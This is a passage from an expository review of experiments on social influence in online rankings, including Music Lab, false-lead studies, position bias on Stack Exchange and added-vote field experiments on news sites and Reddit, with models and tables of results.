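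The evidence therefore favours van de Rijt on the order of the songs and the original researchers on their shares of downloads. The top of the sorted chart was a reasonable place for a visitor to look for a good song, but a band could not have used its place in one chart to predict how many downloads it would have had in another. It remains unknown how much the order in the sorted chart would have improved with more visitors. Van de Rijt later ran his own experiment with enough people to follow the process for longer.

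Music Lab also made it easier for rankings to track quality than many real sites do. It had only 48 songs, added no new ones, and kept out advertising and conversations between participants. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real cultural markets. A larger catalogue would make it harder for a good song to get the first few plays it needs to recover from a low rank.

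### The same design with other crowds

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted-column experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, whom they found largely by emailing people from an unrelated earlier study. Participants in the worlds with counts played 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the previous experiment. Inequality was similar, but unpredictability appeared to be lower, though there were only two worlds with counts to compare. Using songs' shares in the independent world to predict their shares in a world with counts reduced the error by 38%, up from 16%. Salganik and Watts suspect that wider listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. This fits the finding that Music Lab's distortions arose mainly from which songs people chose to play.

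The later experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that counts had no effect on downloading. People downloaded 19.3% of the songs they played when they could see counts and 14.3% when they could not. The counts may have led them to songs they liked better, or a high count may have made them more willing to download what they heard. Either explanation is consistent with the totals.

The older crowd also had different tastes. The correlation between the songs' appeal to the two groups was only 0.37. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half of six of the eight sorted worlds in the younger crowd's experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the older crowd's two worlds. Independent votes measure quality only for the group that casts them, so a ranking that tracks quality perfectly for one audience can mislead another.

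Hashemi and colleagues also repeated the design with AI language models in place of people. They gave each of 13 models 48 new song titles and created thousands of simulated users with different ages, countries and favourite genres. Each user chose four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which songs to recommend. For every model, when the list was sorted by recommendations, the first 30 users' choices predicted later shares better than the independent world did. Popularity came to match independent choices more closely in some worlds and less closely in others, and the average change was close to zero.

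The human worlds had mostly improved under the same test, so self-correction depends on how voters respond to what they see, not only on the design. The comparison between people and models is rough because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music and always examined four songs. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to stay closer to their independent choices, but they did not reliably correct early errors either.

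## Experiments that give the worse option a false lead

In Music Lab, a weak song could stay ahead because people deferred to its download count or because they never played the better songs. Experiments that show each participant only two options remove the second cause. Several also start the worse option far ahead and record how later participants respond.

### People copy less than the theory predicts

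Goeree and co-authors tested the information cascade model in 2007, and van de Rijt reanalysed their results. Groups of 20 or 40 people were shown two urns on computers, one with more red balls and one with more blue. The computer picked an urn at random. Each person in turn drew a ball from it in private, saw every earlier guess in order, and earned money for naming the right urn. Quality here is external because the right answer did not depend on anyone's guess. According to the model, a long run of wrong guesses should never end.

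Participants copied less than the model predicts. When about 90% of earlier guesses were for the wrong urn, 77% of the next guesses were too. When 64% of earlier guesses were wrong, 57% of the next ones were. In both cases the next guesses were wrong less often than the earlier ones, so a wrong majority tends to shrink. The 77% overstates the copying, because some of these people had drawn a ball that pointed to the wrong urn.

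Van de Rijt reads the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s in the same way. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, and the answer was obvious. Before answering, each participant heard five to eight of Asch's confederates give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated it 37% of the time, which became famous as evidence of conformity. But when one other person gave the right answer first, only 9% of participants' answers were wrong. If real participants had answered one after another, the first would have had a 63% chance of breaking the unanimity, and nearly everyone after that would have been right.

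Asch never ran such a sequence, and his lines differed so clearly that his result is a poor guide to two answers of similar quality. A wine tasting by Willer and co-authors shows how much the difference in quality matters. Participants saw four fake ratings that praised one of two identical wines and criticised the other. About 66% then rated the praised wine higher, counting ties as half. The fake ratings also favoured a third wine over the criticised one, but it contained vinegar, and only 17% of participants preferred it.

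### Seven false leads that disappeared

None of these experiments ran long enough to reach a stable result. Van de Rijt therefore recruited 5,068 people on Mechanical Turk for an experiment that could. They chose one option from each of seven pairs, which included wallpapers, pieces of music, film stars running for president and ideas for protecting the environment. He used a pilot study to find pairs that divided opinion, because social influence should affect choices most when people are unsure.

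A control group of about 530 people saw no counts, so their independent choices served as the measure of quality. The worse option in each pair got between 31% and 41% of those choices. In the main condition, about 3,500 people saw a running count for each option. The worse option's count started between 100 and 138 and the better option's between 7 and 9, so the worse option began with a false share of about 93%. The computer then added each real choice to these counts.

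The first 100 people chose the worse option about half the time, so the false lead swayed some of them. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, later participants consistently preferred the better option, and all seven false leads disappeared. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the worse option over the whole experiment, and includes an extra condition described below.

| Pair | No counts | False lead | False lead, exposure tied to popularity |
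|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38.3% | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Wallpaper | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Visual test | 31.2% | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Modern art | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Music | 40.7% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Election candidates | 39.6% | 42.6% | 53.6% |
| Environmental ideas | 31.0% | 35.5% | 55.1% |

The false lead raised the worse option's share of real choices by only two percentage points on average. The options' shares were therefore in the right order with nearly the right gaps between them, which was not true of the sorted charts in Music Lab.

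Correction still took many people. If 39% of newcomers choose the worse option and 61% the better one, every 100 newcomers reduce the lead by 22 votes. A false lead of 110 votes then lasts for about 500 people, all of whom see the options in the wrong order. A lead of 11 votes would last for about 50. So whether self-correction helps on a real site depends on the size of the false lead relative to the number of people who will ever vote.

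### When popularity also controls exposure

In the main condition, participants could consider both options equally easily. In the extra condition, van de Rijt tied exposure to popularity. For each new vote, the computer drew two votes at random from all earlier ones, including the fake votes. If the two were for different options, the next participant saw both options with their vote counts and chose one. If they were for the same option, the computer added another vote for it without asking a participant.

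Let x be the worse option's current share, and let q be the probability that a participant who gets a choice picks it. The next vote goes to the worse option with probability

x² + 2x(1 − x)q

The first term is the chance that both draws are for the worse option. The second is the chance that the draws differ and the participant then picks it. Subtracting x shows which way the share tends to move:

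x(1 − x)(2q − 1)

The lead grows if q is above one half and shrinks if it is below. If participants had ignored the counts, q would have been between 31% and 41%, as in the control group, and all seven leads would have shrunk, but very slowly. With a share of 93% and a q of 37%, the next vote still goes to the worse option 91% of the time, compared with about 50% at the start of the main condition.

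Van de Rijt reports lock-in on the worse option in two pairs, the election candidates and the environmental ideas, where q was above one half. Restricted exposure had kept the displayed lead large, so social influence on participants stayed strong. In the main condition, the influence weakened as people's real choices changed the counts. The result for the candidates is less certain, because 53.6% of about 550 choices is not clearly more than half.

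This design restricts access more than most ranked lists, which let a determined reader scroll down. Van de Rijt also points out that neighbouring places in a sorted list get similar exposure, so a good song in Music Lab could overtake its rivals one at a time. He concludes that when bad options stay popular, the cause is more likely restricted access to better ones than an overwhelming urge to imitate.

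### A jump when an option takes the lead

A later paper by Gelastopoulos, van de Rijt and colleagues qualifies this conclusion. Some people may check only which option is ahead, and so respond to 51% of the votes as they would to 95%. If enough people do this, an option's appeal jumps when it overtakes its rival, which the paper calls the marginal majority effect. This is the jump described earlier that can cause lock-in, and it can occur even when both options get equal exposure.

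Suppose 45% of people would choose the worse option and 55% the better one when the votes are level. The quality gap d is then 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the jump M is 20 points, so that 35% choose the worse option when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead. A lead that the worse option gains by luck can then last, because most newcomers add to it. In general, an option that has just taken the lead gets the next vote with probability

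(1 − d + M) / 2

This is more than one half whenever M is greater than d. Lock-in is then possible regardless of the rest of the influence curve, as long as popularity never makes an option less attractive.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues also prove that, when M is greater than d and neither option has a head start, the probability of lock-in is at least

2(M − d)(1 − d) / ((1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M)

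In the example this is at least 13%, because that figure counts only the cases in which the worse option never falls behind. If the jump were the only social influence, the worse option would end up ahead about 24% of the time.

The worse option's final share would be 55%. Under the S-shaped curves described earlier, shares settle near 0% or 100%, but a jump at the midpoint can give the worse option a narrow, permanent majority. A visitor who saw a score of 5,500 to 4,500 could not tell that an early accident had set the order.

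Gelastopoulos and colleagues looked for such jumps in three earlier experiments. In four of van de Rijt's seven pairs, the worse option's chances rose by 5.5 to 17 points when it went from just behind to just ahead. The quality gaps ranged from 19 to 38 points, and no pair had a jump large enough to overcome its gap. This is consistent with the disappearance of all seven false leads.

The second experiment, by Macy and co-authors, asked Democrats and Republicans in the United States whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. Participants were divided among eight separate worlds, and each learned which party's supporters in their world had agreed more. For 19 of the statements, the party whose supporters were less likely to agree without social influence ended up agreeing more in at least one world. Neither option was better or worse, so the experiment shows only that early answers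 could reverse the order found without social influence. Participants also received the same message whether the difference was small or large, so the display itself created a jump when the lead changed from one party to the other.

The third experiment, from *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* by Frey and van de Rijt (2021), used 30 factual questions with two possible answers and showed the exact number of earlier votes for each answer. The estimated jump exceeded 15 points in eight of the 28 questions with enough data. For consistency, Gelastopoulos and colleagues counted the answer that fewer people chose independently as the worse one, even if it was correct.

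Across the three experiments, the jump was larger than the quality gap for 29 questions, and the worse option finished ahead in at least one run for 28 of them. It did so for only five of the 26 questions where the jump was no larger than the gap. The worse option won 103 of 280 runs in the first group and 8 of 249 in the second.

These figures are less independent than they look. Most of the 29 questions come from the political experiment, where any response to the display guaranteed a jump. The main analysis also used the same data to measure the jumps and count the lock-ins, and a test that separated the two gave only moderate support. The runs ended after 100 to 230 people, so later voters might have corrected some of the wrong majorities.

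In the factual experiment, the jump was largest for geometry questions, which need specialist knowledge, and smallest for visual puzzles. It also seemed weaker in matters of taste. People may follow the majority when they doubt their own judgement, which would explain this pattern. The pattern also suggests that a site that ranks technical answers is at more risk than one that ranks wallpaper.

None of the three experiments moved the leading option to the top, as a ranked list would. Participants who saw exact counts had to work out which option was ahead, and some still responded to the lead. A label such as "top answer" would hide the margin, as the message in the political experiment did. Macy and co-authors noted that such a message makes a majority harder to overturn, because choices for the other option do not weaken the message until that option takes the lead.

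### More accurate voters and less accurate majorities

Frey and van de Rijt tested whether seeing earlier votes helps a group find the right answer. They first ran a laboratory experiment with groups of 10 to 14 people, according to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a news item from van de Rijt's university. The groups answered 30 questions about art, history, equations, geometry and pictures, one person at a time. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly on their own, groups that saw earlier votes reached a correct majority in 160 of 200 cases, compared with 179 for groups that didn't see them. The groups that didn't see earlier votes did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other.

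Yet individual participants were more often right when they could see the votes. Both results can hold because influence makes the members of a group succeed or fail together. In the earlier example, 11 independent voters were each right 60% of the time, and their majority was right about 75% of the time. If visible votes led to 90% of votes being right in 70% of groups, but only 20% being right in the other groups, individuals would be right 69% of the time, up from 60%, while majorities would be right only 70% of the time, down from about 75%.

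A ranking depends on the majority, so it can become less reliable even as each voter becomes better informed. Asking voters whether the displayed scores helped them would not reveal this, because on average the scores did help.

In a second experiment, Frey and van de Rijt used online groups of 15 and 100 people. In the larger groups, people eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. Wrong majorities on difficult questions did not tend to shrink. This fits the marginal majority effect, because the gap between answers is large on an easy question but small enough on a difficult one for a modest jump to overcome.

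People also relied more on the displayed votes as votes accumulated. If a typical participant would be equally likely to choose either answer when the votes were level, Frey and van de Rijt's estimates imply that a 70% majority for one answer would lead them to choose it about 62% of the time among the first 50 voters and about 68% among the last 50. Both figures are below 70%, so this kind of influence alone would let a wrong majority shrink, though very slowly towards the end. But the estimates assume that influence increases smoothly with popularity, so they would miss a jump at the 50% mark.

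The results differed for questions that most people got wrong on their own. In the groups of 100, majorities were right on 9% of these questions without influence and 30% with it, although individuals were no more accurate. Influence made groups less predictable, which helps when the predictable answer is wrong. These groups improved on external quality but got worse on independent-vote quality. The smaller online groups did not improve, and each participant answered only a few questions of this type, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

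### Groups that vote before they see any scores

In those groups, only the first voter saw no earlier votes. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) reports an experiment in which everybody answered independently, then saw the other answers and could revise their own. In each of 60 trials, 20 people answered a factual question, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. They earned more for correct answers.

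In the 33 groups that began with a correct majority, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while in the 26 that began with a wrong majority, it fell by an average of 6.3 points. One group began evenly split. Accuracy rose by about two points on average across all the groups, but those that began with a wrong majority usually got worse. In one of them, the wrong majority grew from 53% to 74%. A single different vote at the start could have removed that majority, but someone who saw only the final count would have thought the group was fairly sure.

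People who were wrong at first changed their answers more often (21%) than people who were right (13%). This was not enough to protect the groups with wrong majorities, because people mostly moved towards whichever answer was ahead.

Numerical estimates can improve while votes get worse. *The Crowd Classification Problem* also reanalyses an experiment in which people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their average guess rose from 435 to 466 after they saw one another's guesses. But if the researchers had asked whether the meal contained fewer than 600 calories, the share of people giving the wrong answer would have risen from 74% to 84%. People with very low guesses had raised them without reaching 600, while some with guesses above 600 had lowered them below it. An up-or-down vote doesn't show this improvement in the average because it records only which side of a line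 each person is on.

Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use one model to account for these experiments and van de Rijt's. If a share x of the votes is correct, the next person answers correctly with probability

(1 − w)I + wS(x)

Here I is the probability of being right alone, and w is the weight the person gives to the crowd. The function S(x) describes someone who relies only on the crowd and exaggerates its preference. In the version they use,

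S(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

so if 60% of votes are correct, this person answers correctly 69% of the time.

When the crowd's weight, w, is small, every large group ends up with the same share of correct answers. When w is large enough, a group can settle on either a correct or a wrong majority. The equation implies that a wrong majority can last only if w is at least about 67% for a question that people answer correctly 60% of the time when alone, and at least about 78% for one they answer correctly 80% of the time. In van de Rijt's earlier example, where people followed the crowd without exaggerating its preference, no weight below 100% could sustain a wrong majority.

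In Yang and Grenier's simulations, groups of 100 ended up with wrong majorities more often when people voted in sequence than when everybody first voted independently and then revised their votes. For sequential voting, w started at zero and rose with the number of earlier votes, much as Frey and van de Rijt observed. Yang and Grenier also looked for the predicted split in data from four experiments, using questions that between 40% and 60% of people answered correctly on their own, and found it in some of them.

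## Experiments that separate position, displayed score and quality

On most voting sites, the item with the highest score also has the highest position, so researchers cannot tell from the votes alone whether people followed the score, the position or their own judgement. Experiments can separate these influences by putting a poor item on top, or by keeping the order and hiding the scores.

In the two-answer experiment described earlier, a false popularity label raised the top answer's share of choices from 52% to 59%. Burghardt and colleagues also fitted a model that treats quality, position and carelessness as separate reasons for a choice, because these averages do not show what happens when the top answer is the worse one.

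They measured an answer's quality by its distance (on a logarithmic scale) from the average guess of 596 other people. The ten questions involved counting dots, estimating the ratio of two areas or lengths, and estimating how many times the letter "r" occurs in the Gettysburg Address.

### How much support the better answer needs

In the model, a share r of people pick an answer at random. Of the others, a share p take the top answer whatever it is, and the rest choose the answer closer to their own guess. Let s be the share of this last group, the unbiased voters, who prefer the better answer. When the better answer is on top, its share of the votes is

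r/2 + (1 − r)(p + (1 − p)s)

When it is at the bottom, its share is

r/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)s

The 586 people who saw no label gave estimates of r = 0.28 and p = 0.05. The 587 who saw the label gave r = 0.08 and p = 0.21, so the label roughly quadrupled position bias. By these estimates, people ignored quality in 32% of choices without the label and 27% with it. But random choices split evenly between the two answers, while position-biased choices all go to the top one.

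Suppose now that the worse answer is on top. The better answer tends to catch up only if it gets more than half of the new votes:

r/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)s > 1/2

Subtracting r/2 from both sides gives

(1 − r)(1 − p)s > (1 − r)/2

and dividing by (1 − r)(1 − p) gives the threshold

s > 1 / (2(1 − p))

The threshold does not depend on r, the share of random voters. With the position bias that Burghardt and colleagues measured without a label, the better answer needs the support of about 53% of unbiased voters. With the label, it needs about 63%. If p is 0.5 or more, even unanimous support from unbiased voters does not guarantee that the better answer will rise. When support is below the threshold, the top answer tends to extend its lead, as in the earlier models with a bonus for first place.

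Position bias also varied between questions. On the five dot-counting questions, the label raised p to 0.36, which puts the threshold at 78%. On the four questions about ratios of lengths and areas, p was 0.15 and the threshold 59%. People who saw no label picked at random most often on the dot-counting questions, in about half of cases, so people may rely on the label most when they have little idea of the answer.

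### Simulated votes on either side of the threshold

To see the combined effect of these choices, Burghardt and colleagues simulated voters with p = 0.2 and r = 0.09, which gives a threshold of 62.5%. The worse answer started either level with the better one or with a lead of 10 or 200 votes, which it might have if someone had posted it first. They recorded which answer was on top after 50, 500 and 20,000 votes.

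When the two answers were close in quality, the worse one usually finished on top if it had a head start, and often did even without one. The problem persisted after 20,000 votes, so it was not a temporary effect of having few votes.

The formulas above show why. The table applies them to four levels of support for the better answer, with the worse answer initially ranked on top.

| Unbiased voters who prefer the better answer | Its share of new votes while at the bottom | Average votes to erase a 10-vote deficit | Average votes to erase a 200-vote deficit |
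|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 44.5% | Deficit tends to grow | Deficit tends to grow |
| 64% | 51.1% | About 460 | About 9,200 |
| 70% | 55.5% | About 90 | About 1,800 |
| 80% | 62.7% | About 40 | About 800 |

At 55%, the result depends heavily on the initial vote counts. If the answers start with equal votes and the site breaks ties at random, the worse answer finishes on top about 30% of the time. If the worse answer starts ten votes ahead, it finishes on top about 92% of the time. At 64%, the better answer is certain to win eventually, but few questions attract enough voters for it to overcome a large head start.

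Van de Rijt's experiment with seven false leads provides a check on this threshold. All seven leads disappeared, even though in five of the pairs only 59% to 62% of people preferred the better option when they saw no counts. The comparison is rough, because some of his participants may also have chosen at random, which would hide stronger support for the better option among the rest. He displayed exact counts but did not move the leading option to the top, and a count alone may have less influence than a top position with a label recommending it.

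Burghardt and colleagues always put the label on the top answer in their experiment, so we don't know whether putting it on the lower answer would have drawn votes away from the top one. Their simulations also assume that p stays the same whether the leader is one vote ahead or a thousand. The corrective ranking rule they built on the model depends on the same assumptions.

### From two answers to eight

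Position can affect choices more in longer lists. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) took ten questions from a forum for English learners on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They asked paid workers to pick the best of either the two or the eight oldest answers to each question. They showed 270 workers the answers in random order without scores. For another 228, they gave each answer a random score, sorted the answers by it, and told the workers that it counted earlier choices.

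With eight answers, people favoured those near the top even when they saw no scores. With two answers and no scores, they slightly favoured the bottom one. The researchers could not explain this result, and it differs from the later experiment, in which the top answer got 52%. Position bias without any label is evidently weak when there are only two answers, and its direction may depend on the task.

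Showing invented scores made people favor the top of the list more. With these scores shown, the upper half of the list got 58% of choices when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight. Yet among answers in the same position, people did not choose those with higher scores significantly more often. They seem to have trusted the order more because it came with scores, without paying much attention to the numbers.

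That reading needs some caution because the researchers always sorted answers by score, so they never showed a high score at the bottom. They mention early results from experiments that did separate score from position, in which scores alone again had little effect, especially when there were many answers.

The researchers also tracked people's mouse movements as a rough measure of attention. When scores were visible, people moved the mouse over the later answers about 5% less often. But with eight answers, people favored the top more than the time they spent on each answer would predict. So position affected both which answers people looked at and which of those they chose.

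Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers, provided a test with real voters. Until August 2009, it listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, then it began ordering them randomly. Comparing votes before and after the change isolates the effect of position, because tied answers displayed the same score.

When two answers had the same score, the older one was up to 30% more likely to get a vote if it always appeared above the newer one than if their order was random. On pages with 15 answers, it got about 45% of the pair's votes when it was always above and about 35% under random order. Both shares were below half because voters tended to prefer the newer answer on such crowded pages. Random order puts the older answer above half of the time, so its share when below must have been about 25%. Moving up one place therefore nearly doubled its share, with no difference in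 score. The effect was smaller on pages with fewer answers, which may be why an earlier analysis that pooled all pages found no significant effect.

### A hundred stories without scores

Position alone can also produce a rich-get-richer process. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, asked people to recommend science stories from a list of 100 without showing them how many votes each story had. They analysed the votes of 1,518 people, who cast about nine each. Each person saw the stories ordered in one of five ways. They measured a story's independent-vote quality as the share of people who voted for it when everyone saw a different random order.

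A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower down. The table shows how well votes matched quality under the other four orders. The researchers used two separate crowds for each of the two orders that changed with the votes.

| Order of the list | Correlation of votes with quality |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.36 |
| Fixed, upside down | 0.35 |
| Most votes first | 0.53 and 0.56 |
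| Most recent vote first | 0.69 and 0.70 |

Sorting by total votes did better than an arbitrary fixed order, so the votes added some information about quality to the ranking. But after about 50 people had voted, the order hardly changed, and later voters gave most of their attention to the same stories.

Different stories benefited in different crowds. Among the best quarter of stories, the two crowds' votes had a correlation of only 0.34, not significantly different from zero. When the list put the most recently recommended story first, and so kept changing, the correlation was 0.81. Nobody saw a score, so herding cannot explain these results. Lerman and Hogg argue that much of the inequality and unpredictability in Music Lab's sorted chart could therefore have arisen without social influence.

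The correlations with quality are probably all underestimates, because the benchmark contains chance error. Only 199 people saw the random orders, which gives an average of 19 votes per story. The same error affects every row of the table, so it is unlikely to explain the large differences between the orders.

### The same stories with their scores

*Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2015) then tested the effect of displaying vote counts. Another 813 people saw the same 100 stories with real vote counts, either in the fixed order or with the most recently voted-for stories first. The study used the votes of people who had seen no counts to estimate how many votes each story would get in each position, and compared these estimates with the votes cast when counts were visible.

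Stories with displayed scores in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter, after allowing for position and content. The same comparison gave a ratio of about four for position and three for the story's appeal. Hogg and Lerman conclude that displayed scores had about half as much effect as position or appeal.

Most stories had few votes. A story appeared in a person's list about 81,300 times, but only 165 of those times with a vote count in the top quarter of the range. The ratio of two for high scores is therefore much less certain than the effect of position, which the researchers could measure in every list.

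Scores also seemed to affect people's judgement of what they had read. People recommended 50% of the stories they opened in full without scores, and 66% with scores. The increase also appeared when the researchers compared the same story with and without scores, so it did not arise simply because scores led people to better stories. For stories with counts above the median on the person's list, the rate was 75%.

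This looks like herding, but people who saw scores also opened fewer stories. Among the quarter or so of people who opened any, the average number opened fell from 4.3 to 2.5. Those who saw scores may have opened only stories that already interested them. If so, a higher rate of recommendation would not mean that the scores had changed their minds.

In Music Lab, by contrast, visible counts barely changed the share of plays that led to a download. Hogg and Lerman suggest this may be because visitors to Music Lab chose songs for themselves, whereas the readers of science stories chose what to recommend to others. Votes on a site are closer to recommendations, so Music Lab may understate how much scores influence voters.

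Displaying scores made the distribution of votes more unequal but had no clear effect on how well votes tracked quality. With the most recently recommended story first, the correlation between votes and estimated quality was 0.77 without scores and 0.79 with them. In the fixed order, it was 0.45 without scores and 0.34 with them. That drop was not statistically significant, but with so few crowds, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy. These correlations are higher than those in the table because this analysis estimated quality with a model that adjusts for position.

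People who saw scores spent about 20% less time on the task, and the crowd still reached a similar result. But Hogg and Lerman did not display scores in a list sorted by total votes. Most voting sites do, and that combination is where the effects of position and displayed scores could reinforce each other.

### Scores on a copy of Reddit's feed

*The Ranking Effect* found a similar effect of position in an imitation of r/popular. People selected posts less often when they appeared lower down, but did not think less of them. The experiment also tested displayed scores by showing some participants each post's upvotes and number of comments, and showing others the same posts without them.

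Each step down the list of ten lowered the odds that a participant would select a post by 6.6%, whether or not scores were visible. Showing scores did not strengthen position bias, although it had in the forum experiment. Higher scores did not clearly increase selections either. Position affected selections even though only about 5% of participants mentioned it as a reason for their choices. About 5% mentioned upvotes, and 94% mentioned content.

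The result for scores doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Each additional 1,000 upvotes changed the odds of selection by an estimated 0.3%, with a plausible range from −0.6% to 1.2%. For two posts 20,000 upvotes apart, that range means the more popular post's odds could be between 11% lower and 27% higher. Most of the posts also had tens of thousands of upvotes already, so their scores gave readers little reason to prefer one to another. Scores might have had more influence on a choice between a post with three upvotes and one with 300.

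A similar reservation applies to the finding that position did not affect people's opinions. Participants rated each post in a pop-up window that covered the rest of the feed, so they may no longer have been thinking about the post's position.

### Which kind of feedback matters more

Whether position or score matters more seems to depend on how much of the list people see. When there were two answers and everyone saw both, the popularity label had more effect than position alone. In a list of 100 stories, where the lower ones got much less attention, position had more effect than the displayed count.

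Data from live sites also suggest that scores matter less, and position more, than a simple analysis would indicate. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019), Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram analysed votes on Stack Exchange. Good answers attract both early and late votes, which can look like herding in an ordinary regression. To avoid this, the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in early votes or position that are unrelated to an answer's quality.

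They found that ordinary regression overstated the influence of an answer's first votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of its initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. It also understated the advantage of answerers with gold badges, which signal reputation and affect votes themselves. The corrections depend on the assumption that the chosen differences are unrelated to quality, which the data cannot fully confirm.

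Hiding the scores would therefore leave much of the feedback in place on a long list, because earlier votes would still determine what later voters see. It could remove most of the feedback on a page with two or three short answers.

### Visible votes that chose better explanations

Feedback does not necessarily make a ranking worse. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (Celis, Krafft and Kobe, 2016) provides the strongest experimental evidence for this. It used an external measure of quality, based on how much people learned from the explanations a crowd had voted for.

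The experiment had 1,211 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk for two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art. In each course, ten people answered questions and explained their answers. Other people then upvoted the explanations they thought were good. Three groups of 25 saw the votes of earlier members of their group, and a fourth group of 25 did not. About 100 new people per group then took a test with the help of the two explanations the group had ranked highest for each lesson. These new people also rated their own skill before and after the course, on a scale from 0 to 4.

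For comparison, some learners saw explanations that the researchers had picked at random, and others saw the ones that the researchers, acting as experts, had graded highest. Outside professors also graded every explanation. The table compares the explanations chosen by visible votes with the rest.

| Visible votes compared with | Self-reported learning | Test scores | Professors' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
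| Hidden votes | Higher (p = 0.0005) | Higher, not significant | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Random choice | Higher (p = 0.002) | Higher, significant only in art | Higher on average |
| Experts' choice | Higher (p = 0.04) | Higher, significant only in art | Lower, significant |

People who learned from explanations chosen by visible votes believed they had learned more than people who learned from explanations chosen by hidden votes, but their test scores were not reliably better. Self-reports after the course correlated with test scores at only 0.31. Celis and colleagues suspect that the test was too imprecise to detect a real difference. That is possible, but there is no sign of one in the professors' grades either.

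The two voting conditions also differed in how the page ordered the explanations. It sorted them by score when votes were visible and showed them in random order when votes were hidden. The experiment therefore compares an ordinary upvote list, which has both displayed scores and sorting by score, with a list that has neither. This comparison is useful for someone designing a site, but it cannot show whether any benefit came from the scores or from the order.

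Luck may also have played a part. Each course had only one group with hidden votes, and 25 independent votes do not reliably show which of two explanations of similar quality is better. If 50% of voters would approve of one explanation and 40% of another, the better one ranks higher only about three quarters of the time. A few unlucky choices by that group would have affected all of its learners, and testing more learners would not have corrected this.

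The comparison with random choice gives another reason for doubt. Explanations chosen by visible votes beat those chosen by hidden votes at least as clearly as they beat randomly chosen ones, and the groups were about the same size. Learners who saw explanations chosen by hidden votes therefore probably reported no more learning than those who saw random ones. Either the hidden voters chose unusually badly, or self-reported learning is a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

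Celis and colleagues found more unequal votes in the art course when votes were visible, which suggests herding, but no clear difference in the programming course. They also suggest a mechanism other than copying. Learners saw two explanations together, while the experts had graded each one separately. Voters who could see the scores might have supported an explanation that complemented the current leader, and so produced a better pair. Voters who saw no scores could not have coordinated in this way.

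## Field experiments that add votes on live sites

Researchers cannot rerun a live site's history, but they can give one upvote to each of a random set of new items, leave the others alone, and record what users do next. Because the choice is random, the two groups have the same quality on average. If one group later does clearly better, the added vote is the likely reason.

Most experiments that add votes on live sites don't measure quality, because the design doesn't require it. They can show that luck changes scores, but not whether a lucky item was worse than the items it overtook. On many sites an added vote also changes an item's position, so its effect combines herding with extra exposure.

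### A vote that changes only the score

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, published in *Science* in 2013. They added upvotes or downvotes to new comments on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Users cast 308,515 ratings on those comments, about three per comment, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*.

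The next person to view a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if the researchers had already done so. Comments the researchers upvoted finished with scores 25% higher on average than comments they left alone, and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. Comments received only about three ratings each, however, so a 25% rise in the average score is less than one point.

Added downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, explains that some users followed the downvote while others corrected it with an upvote, and the two responses cancelled out. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that this asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users generally tended to upvote.

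Glenski and Weninger (2016) report in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site ordered comments only by time. An added vote couldn't move a comment up the page, so the displayed score is the main explanation for the effect. A high score might still have attracted people who vote generously, rather than changing anyone's vote. The researchers could check this because they observed the same users many times. Taylor reports that the added votes drew more people into voting but did not clearly attract a different kind of voter. The added votes also changed the share of upvotes within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was herding.

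Added upvotes raised scores in the politics, business, and culture and society sections, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

### A vote that also changes position

On Reddit, an early vote affects both a post's score and its position. Under the formula Reddit had published, going from one net vote to two helped a post as much as being almost four hours newer. Glenski and Weninger tested the combined effect between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, their program found the newest post on the site and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, with equal probability. A separate program did the same for new comments on a post rising in popularity. The added vote came immediately or after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the programs recorded each final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

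| Added vote | Posts, compared with no added vote | Comments, compared with no added vote |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 11.0% higher score | No clear difference in average score |
| Downvote | 5.2% lower score | 37.4% lower score |

Posts with an added upvote finished with a little over 32 points on average, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. The added vote brought in roughly three more points from other users. Most posts finished with two points or fewer whatever the researchers did, and the gains were concentrated among the more successful posts. An added upvote made a post 7.9% more likely to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. An added downvote did not noticeably reduce a post's chance of a very high score.

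Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts mainly to exposure. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so a post that more people see will usually gain points. They expected immediate votes to matter more than delayed ones, but the delay made no clear difference to posts' average scores. This may be because most posts get few votes in their first hour, so an added vote still stands out at the end of that hour.

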